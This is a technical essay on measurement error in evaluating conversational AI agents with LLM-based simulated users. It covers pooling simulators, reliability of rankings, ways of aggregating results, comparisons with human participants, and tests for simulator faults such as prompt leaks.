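The earlier case had b = 2 and σ = 4. If the score from one run through all the tasks has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, about the average in the experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, then one run with one simulator has a typical error of 5.2 points. Four runs with that simulator reduce the error to 4.7, and unlimited runs reduce it to 4.5. Four simulators with one run each reduce it to 3.1, using the same number of conversations as four runs with one simulator.

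Error bars that ignore the simulator therefore become more misleading as the test grows, because they shrink towards zero around an estimate that is still off by several points. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with judges. Intervals that should contain the right value 95% of the time did so less often as the number of items rose. Experimental psychologists face the same choice between more people and more trials per person. In virtual experiments on recorded reaction times, *How Many Participants?* found that researchers with a fixed number of trials were usually most likely to detect an effect if they spread the trials over many participants.

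A developer can use several simulators while running only one conversation per task, by switching to the next simulator in rotation for each new task. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, proved that rotation is the most efficient way to use a fixed panel of judges when the judges differ only by constant amounts in how lenient they are. They tested it on five chat models with five judgments per question. A single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of trials, while rotating judges disagreed with it in 20%. Because the comparison is with the panel's own verdict, any bias that all five judges share remains in both the rotated result and that verdict.

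Rotation gives each simulator different tasks, so a developer can't easily tell whether two simulators' results differ because of the simulators or because one had harder tasks. When the test compares two agents, both need the same simulator on each task.

### Four published success rates

The four success rates that Seshadri and colleagues published for GPT-4o average 70.5%, with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Chance variation between runs accounts for about a seventh of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be roughly 3.8 points. A result from one such simulator would therefore typically differ from the average of all similar simulators by about 4 points, and the mean of four would differ from it by about 2.

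Four values are too few to estimate σ precisely. If the specific errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval is 2.3 to 15 points for the standard deviation and 64% to 77% for the mean success rate. Leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have seen the tasks in training, lowers the mean to 68.7% and the standard deviation to 2.3 points. Simulators from the same family don't reliably give similar rates here either, since the lowest and highest rates both came from Claude Sonnet models.

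None of this bears on b, which leaves the spread of the four rates unchanged however large it is.

### Differences between systems

A developer choosing between agents A and B needs only the contrast between them. If the shared error is b_A for one agent and b_B for the other, the expected squared error of the measured contrast is

(b_A − b_B)² + σ_D²/K

where σ_D² is the variance, across simulators, of the difference between the two specific errors. When the shared error is the same for both agents, the first term is zero. When it differs, even the order can come out wrong. In an invented example, agent A succeeds with 60% of real customers and agent B with 55%, but the simulators add 4 points to A and 12 to B, which gives 64% and 67%. B now looks better, and a larger pool will only make the developer more confident of the wrong order.

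Simulator bias can affect some agents more than others. Zhou and colleagues observed that simulated customers tend to give more information up front than real ones. This helps an agent that forgets to ask for an order number more than one that always asks. Bias also can't raise every agent's success rate by ten points if one of them already succeeds 95% of the time.

In Zerhoudi's survey data, well over half of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when countries were compared. Zerhoudi adds that for interactive systems, whether the error is equal across systems "must be tested", and mentions a search simulator that overstated results most on the turns where real users found little. A bias like that would overstate the weaker system's performance more than the stronger one's.

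Errors specific to one simulator can also cancel when that simulator is used to compare two agents. If these errors have variance σ² for each agent and correlation r between the two agents, the error in the difference between their success rates has variance σ_D² = 2σ²(1 − r). The difference is less sensitive to the choice of simulator than a single success rate only when r is above one half. PayPal's comparison, where new simulators raised every agent's score by 5 to 11 points, is consistent with a high r. On NAVER's telecom tasks, the new simulated customer raised one agent's score by 27 points and a close rival's by 0.3, so almost nothing cancelled.

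### How many simulators a ranking needs

Generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing, splits the variation in scores by source. Some of it comes from real differences between the agents, and some from agents doing relatively better on certain tasks or with certain simulators. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to leaderboards where the same model runs inside different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. With simulators in the place of scaffolds, their formula for the reliability of a ranking is

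R = V_A / (V_A + V_AT/n_T + V_AS/n_S + V_E/(n_T × n_S))

V_A is the variance between agents after averaging over tasks and simulators. V_AT and V_AS measure how much the agents' relative standing changes with the task and with the simulator, and V_E is the remaining variation. n_T and n_S are the numbers of tasks and simulators. R is 1 when the measured differences between agents are entirely stable and 0 when they are entirely noise. If a simulator raises every agent's score equally, R is unaffected because the agents' order can't change.

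Adding tasks eventually removes every unwanted term except V_AS/n_S. Hardy and colleagues found that this limit matters in practice: with the few scaffolds available, even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Once tasks are plentiful, the number of simulators needed for a given reliability is

n_S = (R / (1 − R)) × (V_AS / V_A)

Suppose, in another invented case, that the agents' success rates have a standard deviation of 6 points and the agent-by-simulator effects have a standard deviation of 4 points. Two simulators are enough for a reliability of 0.8, and four are enough for 0.9. If the agents are closer together, with a standard deviation of 2 points, reaching the same reliabilities takes 16 and 36 simulators.

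Published scores allow a rough estimate of reliability for rankings of real agents. Comparing the two PayPal set-ups that shared a judge gives a reliability of about 0.95 for a ranking from one set of simulators, so a second set would add little. The same calculation for NAVER's three agents on telecom tasks gives 0.91, even though the top two changed places, because the third agent trails by more than 40 points and comes last with either simulator. For the top two alone, the estimate is zero. A developer should therefore calculate reliability only for the agents they are still choosing between. Any such estimate is crude with two simulators and a handful of agents.

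High reliability also doesn't make a ranking correct. If all simulators favour the same agent, that advantage is included in V_A as if it were a real difference between agents.

Messing recommends estimating the variances from a small pilot in which every judge scores every item, then calculating which addition would reduce the error most. The same pilot design suits simulators. Messing also treats the judges as a fixed set, since researchers usually choose them on purpose. Similarly, a developer who cares only about four particular simulators can run all four, which leaves no sampling error from the choice of simulators. The σ²/K term matters when the developer wants to generalize to other simulators.

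### Ways of combining the results

The mean success rate across simulators estimates how often an agent succeeds with a typical simulator of the kind in the pool. It is also a reasonable estimate of the success rate with people if the error that the simulators share is small.

The minimum score shows how the agent does with the least favourable customer tested. That suits a developer who wants to avoid bad failures, but one defective simulator can determine it. The minimum also falls as the pool grows, so scores from pools of different sizes are not comparable. With normally distributed errors and σ = 4, the expected lowest of four results is about 4 points below the mean, and the expected lowest of ten is about 6 points below. A stricter rule credits the agent with a task only if it succeeds with every simulator. This resembles pass^k, the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed,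 which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends as a pessimistic bound.

If simulators are known to be too favourable, their lowest result may be closer to the human result than their mean is. In the invented case with a shared error of 10 points, the lowest of four results is about 6 points too high on average. Using the lowest result is a crude correction, and it increases the error if the simulators are actually too harsh.

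Combining ranks makes sense when different simulators' scores fall at different points on the scale, as the relevance scores did in Bernard and Balog's recommender study. The Borda count adds up the points each system gets for its position in each ranking. With complete rankings, this produces the same order as the average rank and, as *fev-bench* (2025) shows, as the average share of pairwise wins. The Kemeny order is the one that reverses the fewest pairs in the original rankings. *What are the best systems?* (2022) uses Borda as an approximation because the Kemeny order is hard to compute for long lists, but for five agents a computer can try all 120 orders.

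Methods of combining rankings can disagree. Suppose three simulators rank the agents A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three positions, B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, but the Kemeny order puts A first, as three of the five simulators do. A would also win the Borda count if C were left out of the test. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) summarises, shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Ranks also discard the size of each gap, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of fifteen points.

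Reporting the spread across simulators beside the mean shows how much the result depends on the simulator. The standard deviation is better for this than the range, which tends to widen as more simulators are added. For a choice between two agents, the useful spread is in the difference between their scores, calculated separately for each simulator.

### An accurate simulator among poor ones

Averaging several simulators can be less accurate than using the best one alone. If one simulator's estimate is 1 point too high and three others are 8 points too high, their average is 6.25 points too high. But the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of its members, so by that measure pooling is, on average, at least as good as picking one simulator at random.

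If two simulators' specific errors are independent, adding the worse one to the better one harms the estimate only when it is considerably worse. If the better simulator has specific variance σ₁² and the worse has σ₂², their average has a specific variance of (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4, which is below σ₁² whenever σ₂² is less than 3σ₁². For example, when the better simulator has a typical specific error of 3 points, adding one with 5 points reduces the error slightly, to 2.9, while adding one with 8 points increases it to 4.3.

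Kohli's results with a panel of judges support the objection. On one of the three datasets, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel's majority vote 77.7%. On another the figures were 91.2% and 88.7%, and on the third the panel was ahead by a negligible 0.2 points. But Kohli could identify the best judge only because 100 people had labelled every item. The best judge was also Qwen3-32B on the first kind of sentence pair but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a developer who had chosen a judge using one dataset would not have had the best one for the other.

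Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, a model's general capability did not reliably predict how closely it resembled real users, so choosing the strongest model is not a reliable way to pick a simulator. A developer could instead weight simulators by their measured accuracy, but that requires human results, and imprecise weights can give a worse estimate than equal weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that a plain average of forecasts has repeatedly beaten sophisticated weighting schemes, largely because the weights contain estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are.

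Equal weighting is a sensible default when the developer knows nothing about the simulators' relative accuracy, but not when one of them has a visible fault. If a simulator playing a customer repeatedly loses track of the item it is supposed to return, the developer can leave that simulator out of the average without needing results from human users.

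## Comparisons with real people on the same tasks

Only results from people can show how large the shared error is. Zhou and colleagues hired 451 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to play the customer in all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered every task once, for 495 conversations in total. Zhou and colleagues then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent for both people and simulators.

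Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with the agent on a web page, typed a stop command when the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey about the agent. A language model then screened the conversations and kept those in which the participant followed the instruction with reasonable effort and invented nothing. In a check on 51 conversations, an author agreed with 94% of those the model accepted. The screening probably raised the human success rate a little, since the agent is likely to fail when a participant misreads the instruction or makes up an order number.

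### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It is a plain average of six scores:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The first four scores compare behaviour, which a program measures by matching words and patterns in the user's messages. D1, communication style, covers such things as message length, polite words and dashes. D2, information pattern, covers how much the user reveals in the first two messages and how many identifiers, such as order numbers, each message contains. D3, clarification, covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty. D4, error reaction, covers emotional language, accusations and changes of strategy. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

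100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

People used polite words in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness. The score depends only on the ratio between the two rates. A simulator that shows a behaviour twice as often as people scores 67, whether the behaviour rises from 1% to 2% of messages or from 20% to 40%. Rare behaviours therefore count as much as common ones.

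ECE is the calibration error. To compute it, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and average the groups' absolute gaps between simulated and human success rates. Eval measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's answers about the same conversations.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
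| D1, communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| D2, information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| D3, clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| D4, error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Eval, survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.081 | 0.140 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

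The human column compares the three human groups with one another, so it shows how high a score is realistic. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. Communication style and survey answers account for about two thirds of that gap.

A developer who wants to predict an agent's success rate cares mainly about calibration, which makes up only a sixth of the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 28th of the 31 simulators on the index, yet it has the lowest calibration error, equal to that between groups of people. Across the simulators, the rank correlation between the four behaviour scores and calibration error is only about 0.13. Bernard and Balog's distinction between simulators that resemble users and simulators that predict results therefore matters in practice. Choosing a pool's members by their index scores would do little to make the pool's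 success rates accurate.

### An easier customer

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. That highest figure is not typical. The gap between a simulator's overall success rate and the human rate can't exceed the simulator's calibration error, and the median calibration error is 0.123, so at least half the simulators were within about 12 points of the human rate. By the same reasoning, an average over all 27 general-purpose simulators would be at most about 13 points too high.

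Zhou and colleagues attribute the inflated rates to simulators that are too cooperative. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one retail task, a participant returning an air purifier gave only a name and zip code, failed the identity check, and tried again with a user name. When later asked which order he meant, he answered "I am not sure", and he needed eight turns in total. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered every part of the agent's first question in full sentences and finished in three turns.

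People and GPT-4o also reacted differently when the agent made a mistake. When it opened the wrong airline reservation, a participant repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested starting with another reservation. GPT-4o changed strategy in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures include messages unrelated to errors, so they show a general difference in behaviour rather than how each responded to mistakes.

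Similar habits appear outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones, all about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations, compared with 4.7% for people. They promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6% for people, and wrote almost five times as much per turn. The two sets of conversations involved different tasks and partly different assistants, but that can hardly explain differences this large.

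The same bias affects ratings. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative 1.11 points higher than participants did on a three-level question, and also overstated participants' willingness to use the agent again. However, it rated task success slightly lower than they did. In the study by Wang and colleagues, simulated users rated the detail of the assistant's answers at an average of 1.997 on a scale from 0 to 2, while people gave an average of 1.65.

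The 63.6% success rate with people comes from τ-bench's script, and participants often disagreed with it. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the script failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it passed. Some of this disagreement arises because an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request can pass the script's check even though the customer didn't get what they wanted. Even a pool that predicted the script's result perfectly would therefore be a poor measure of customer satisfaction.

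### Asking a simulator to be difficult

Zhou and colleagues tested whether instructions could make a simulator less cooperative. They prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors, and compared this prompt with the default one on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Default prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
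| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to reveal information, as intended, but it also doubled the rate of hedging, which had been about right. Emotional words became rarer even though the simulator was told to express frustration. The index fell by 6.3 points and the calibration error rose by more than half. The experiment shows that correcting a simulator's most visible faults can make the success rate less accurate, though Zhou and colleagues rightly say that one small experiment doesn't show that prompting can't work.

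### Why the average stays too high

Pooling simulators would cancel out some of their habits. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages and UserLM-8b in only 3.0%. Their average, 8.8%, is close to the human rate of 7.3%, although neither model talks like a person. Pooling would not correct excessive politeness, long messages or early disclosure, because general-purpose models tend to overdo all three. Most of these models also overstate the agent's success rate, so a larger pool of them would still overstate it.

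The four trained simulators all gave the agent a lower success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to realism. For example, UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. This weakens the case that the low scores it produced in the experiment by Naous and colleagues are a more realistic estimate.

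A pool that mixes general-purpose and trained simulators could therefore match the human success rate by accident. Suppose an agent succeeds 70%, 73% and 76% of the time with three general-purpose simulators and 36% of the time with a trained one that keeps losing track of its task. The average is 63.75%, almost exactly the human rate that Zhou and colleagues measured. But the errors that cancel have different causes. A new agent that was better at getting confused customers back on track would succeed much more often with the trained simulator. This would raise the average even if the agent did no better with real customers, who were not confused in that way.

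Shared error can also come from the program that runs the simulator. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compares people and simulated users as they cook in a virtual kitchen with an assistant's help. The simulated users reproduced most of the differences between human personas, such as differences in trust in the assistant, but spoke to the assistant much more often than people did. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the program repeatedly prompts the model to decide whether to speak. If so, any model in that program would probably speak too often, and using several models from different companies would not correct the error.

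### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues gave fewer tasks to a wider range of people. They recruited about 340 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each completed four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the 18 tasks, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both user and agent. They then grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each group. This selection fixed the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks at 50%.

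With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points less than with simulated users. The calibration error was larger, at 15.1 points, because errors at different levels of simulated success had opposite signs and partly cancelled out in the overall rate. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had completed in three of the five runs (60%), it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are and moderately difficult ones look easier.

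Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the five runs that sorted the tasks also supplied the simulated success rates. A task that the agent passes one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs. Its simulated success rate would then be 0%, but its success rate with real people would still be about 20%. This effect, called regression to the mean, also makes tasks that happened to succeed in all five runs tend to have lower success rates with people.

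The table shows how large the effect would be if the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In that case, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected success rate of (k + 1)/7 in new runs.

| Successes in five runs | Simulated rate used in the comparison | Expected rate in new runs with the same simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
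| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The two rates differ by 8.6 points on average. Because each level has only three tasks and the human results vary somewhat by chance, even a simulator that matched people perfectly would have an expected calibration error of about 11 points. If most tasks almost always succeed or almost always fail, that error would be closer to 9 points. More than half of the reported 15.1 points could therefore come from the way the study sorted and sampled its tasks.

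Regression to the mean doesn't fully explain these results. People's success rate on the hardest tasks was about twice the 14% in the table. The drop from 60% to 39% is also much too large to be regression alone, since the expected rate at that level is 57%. But each of these figures depends on three tasks, so one unusual task could change it substantially.

The same noise affects an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to limit its politeness and ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which they take as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But under the assumption behind the table, about 11 tasks would have moved if they had repeated the original runs with no change to the prompt. A better design would sort the tasks using one set of runs and compare people with a second set. Zhou and colleagues largely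 avoid the problem because they sort tasks by average success over all 31 simulators, which is much less affected by chance.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of failures and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24.5% and the user in 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

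### Different people, different success rates

The human results also differed between groups of users. Among Americans, Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
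| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of SAE speakers' tasks and 39.4% of AAVE speakers' tasks. Both groups were real people, so the sorting of tasks can't have produced this gap. It remained clear after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The design can't separate dialect from race, because every SAE speaker was white and every AAVE speaker was Black. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 points, but that comparison includes only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

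A pool of simulators therefore has no single human success rate to match. The 11-point gap between the two American groups is wider than the 8.9-point range across the four simulated customers in the same paper. An average that matched one group would be 11 points off for the other, and a pool can't correct this unless some of its members behave like the group it misses.

Seshadri and colleagues added a local first name and a city to the simulator's prompt, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, but this did not reliably reduce calibration error. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyan ones and hardly changed for Nigerian ones. They sorted the tasks again each time, so chance may account for much of these differences.

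### Nine assistants instead of one

People talked to only one agent in each of the τ-bench studies, so these studies can't show whether simulators get the differences between agents right. Zhou and colleagues reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order on the index stayed much the same. But GPT-3.5-turbo's calibration error fell from 0.339 to 0.105, while the errors of the other four rose slightly. The human results still came from conversations with GPT-5.2, so the lower error doesn't mean that GPT-3.5-turbo had become accurate. It does suggest that changing the agent affected the results with GPT-3.5-turbo far more than those with the other simulators. Such a difference can distort a comparison between agents.

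*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine assistants. About half were on mathematics problems and half on writing a document such as an email or a blog post. Workers rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated the simulated conversations. Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels or with each of three document types, and measured how well the simulated and human averages agreed in rank.

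With a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the prompt included a profile of the user being simulated. For mathematics, the best profile described only how the person interacted, for example how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. For documents, it also included the person's writing style and preferences. In the mathematics tasks, adding a profile shortened the average simulated message from 90 words to 24, while people averaged 16. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about $0.10, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

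Some of this improvement may be circular, because GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same human conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. If an assistant explained badly and the student kept asking what it meant, the profile would describe a student who often asks for clarification, which would give the simulator a hint about the assistant's quality. A fairer test would take the profile from a person's conversation with one assistant and use it to predict how that person rated another assistant.

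Dou and colleagues also tried five models as the simulator, each with the best profile. For mathematics, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.77 and three others about 0.73. For documents, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 0.74, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 reached about 0.71. With 27 groups, differences of 0.03 or 0.04 are too small to identify a best model. Adding a profile improved the correlation by about 0.15, so describing the user better improved agreement with people more than switching between the leading models did. They did not average the five simulators' ratings, so their results don't show whether a pool would have agreed with people better than the best single simulator.

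GPT-4o's ratings of the original human conversations correlated with the workers' own ratings at 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents. The simulator with a profile came close to that limit for mathematics, so a pool of simulators could improve little there unless the judge also improved, but there is more room for improvement on documents. Rank correlation can be high even when every rating is too high, and part of it may reflect differences between easy and hard problems rather than between assistants.

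Human ratings also vary a great deal. When two workers used the same assistant for the same mathematics problem, only one of them solved it in 35% of cases. Because of this variation, a human benchmark needs many people, just as a pool needs more than one simulator.

### Role-players and real customers

The participants in the τ-bench studies were paid to follow someone else's shopping instructions. A real customer knows which lamp they bought without checking a sheet of instructions, so some mistakes that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to users may come from the role-play. But a real customer may also lose patience and leave, while a participant has agreed to finish the task. The human success rates may therefore be too low or too high for real customers, and the errors measured against them are uncertain for the same reason.

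*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who were considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator everything said so far and asked for the customer's next message. A language model then rated the interest shown in the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

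When Claude played the customer, it overstated interest by 0.09 points where the real customer went on to buy and by 0.40 points where the real customer did not. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones appeared to be considering the purchase, so a pushy sales agent would look more effective than it is. DeepSeek made almost the same errors, 0.10 points for buyers and 0.43 for non-buyers. Averaging the two models would therefore remove almost none of this error, even though they come from different companies in different countries.

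Chen also told Claude that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. Its error for non-buyers fell to 0.10, but for buyers it became 0.19 points too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, because the simulator still couldn't identify who should lose interest.

That standard is too strict, because nobody could tell from the conversation so far whether the customer will buy. Suppose half of all customers say "no thanks" and leave, and the other half ask about the price and buy. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time. It would seem too interested compared with the people who left and too reluctant compared with those who bought, which is the pattern Chen found after adding the instruction. When the results are weighted by the actual numbers of buyers and non-buyers, the instruction reduced the average error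 from about 0.31 points to 0.02. Both models show too much interest under the ordinary prompt, so adding a second model could not correct the error, but changing the prompt may have removed most of it in this case.

Training on real customers' chats can also make a simulator more lifelike. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats between customers and human staff of a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers from the researchers' own company, Orange, then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins. Real conversations scored 1111 for realism, and those from the best trained model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen, scored 1103. GPT-4o-mini, which was only given a prompt,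 came last with 845.

This result is more encouraging than the poor performance of trained simulators on τ-bench. One likely reason is that Veyret and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same kind of conversation, whereas the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested were trained on other material and then had to follow detailed shopping instructions. But Veyret and colleagues assessed the conversations on qualities such as realism and coherence, and did not use the simulated customers to estimate an agent's success rate, which their models might still get wrong.

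People's failure to spot a simulator is also weak evidence that it behaves like a person. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, four annotators picked the simulated user as the real one in 46% of 312 comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The volunteers at Orange did about as badly with the trained Qwen model, yet a classifier that read whole conversations distinguished Qwen's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time. Some of the clues may have been in the support agent's messages, since Qwen wrote both sides. When the classifier judged single customer messages in real conversations, its accuracy was 77.9% for Qwen and 92.9% for GPT-4o-mini.

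Language-model judges were worse than the volunteers at recognising realism. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it rated its own simulated customers as more coherent than real ones. Veyret and colleagues suggest that it may have favoured its own writing. A developer who used such a judge to choose simulators for a pool would have kept the one that people found least realistic.

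## Tests of simulators for known faults

A developer who can't recruit people for every test can still check each simulator for particular faults before adding it to a pool. These checks matter most for faults in the prompt or the test program, because all the simulators in the pool share those faults and averaging their results doesn't remove the effects.

### A leak built into the prompt

In iEvaLM, a 2023 method for evaluating recommenders, a language model plays someone looking for a particular item, such as a film, and the recommender succeeds if it suggests that item. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) reported in *How Reliable Is Your Simulator?* that the set-up leaked the target items to the recommender, which inflated its scores.

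The leak starts with the simulator's prompt, which contains the film's title so that the simulator can recognise the right suggestion. When the recommender asks what the user would like to watch, the simulator mentions the title instead of describing a taste. The recommender then suggests that film. The scoring program finds a match and records a success, although the recommender has only repeated the title the simulator gave it.

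Using several models would not fix this leak, because each would get the title from the same prompt. Some models might reveal the title less often than others, but revealing it can only help the recommender, so the errors would all raise the measured success rate. Suppose a recommender finds the right film 30% of the time without a leak, and always finds it when the simulator names it. If three simulators name the film in 20%, 40% and 60% of conversations, the measured success rates are 44%, 58% and 72%. Their average, 58%, is almost twice the true rate. It would be better to describe the film to the simulator without naming it and let the scoring program check for a match.

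A list of films the user has already watched can cause a similar problem. Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, found that simulators given such a list tended to repeat titles from it. They had a language model condense up to five of the films into a short description of the user's taste, with no titles. They inspected 100 samples and found none that reproduced a title.

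### Five behaviour tests

Leaks are faults in the test's design. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes five tests for unrealistic behaviour in the simulator itself. The simulator must name films to talk about, say whether it likes a given film, give an opinion in its own words, ask for a recommendation, and respond to one. The researcher then compares many simulated users' answers with those of real users.

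Yoon and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. A simulator that fails one is unrealistic in that respect, but one that passes all five may still behave oddly in a longer conversation. They used only film data and tested only OpenAI models with simple prompts.

Nair and colleagues later repeated several of the tests with data from Amazon reviews. They measured variety with entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories.

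| Measure | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of films mentioned | 10.07 | 6.64 | 6.60 | 7.63 |
| Variety of sentiment in opinions | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.36 |
| Correlation with users' real likes and dislikes | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

These models are old, but their results show how a behaviour test can separate shared errors from simulator-specific ones. All three models mention a narrower range of films than people do, so pooling their scores would leave most of that gap. Only the two GPT models have the fault of uniform sentiment, so adding Llama to the pool would dilute it.

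The third measure tests whether the simulator can say if the user liked a film, but the prompt includes the user's rating of that film, for example 3.43 out of 5. A simulator can therefore do well by applying a cut-off to that number, without modelling the user's taste.

### Simulators that accept too much

Nair and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that simulated users accept most of the films a recommender suggests, whatever their stated preferences, whereas real users reject nearly half. A simulator like that would make a poor recommender look good.

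The proposed remedy is to tune the prompt automatically. A batch of simulated users answers the test questions, a second language model criticises the answers, and the program rewrites the prompt. This cycle runs three times. The criteria include target ranges taken from human data, so the program should not reward more variety than people show.

Tuning brought the variety of films mentioned to 9.27, close to the human figure of 10.07. But the tuned prompt asks for films from at least four continents and several decades, so the simulator may just be following that instruction. Nair and colleagues also report 9.27 after replacing the list of films with a summary, so it is unclear how much the tuning contributed.

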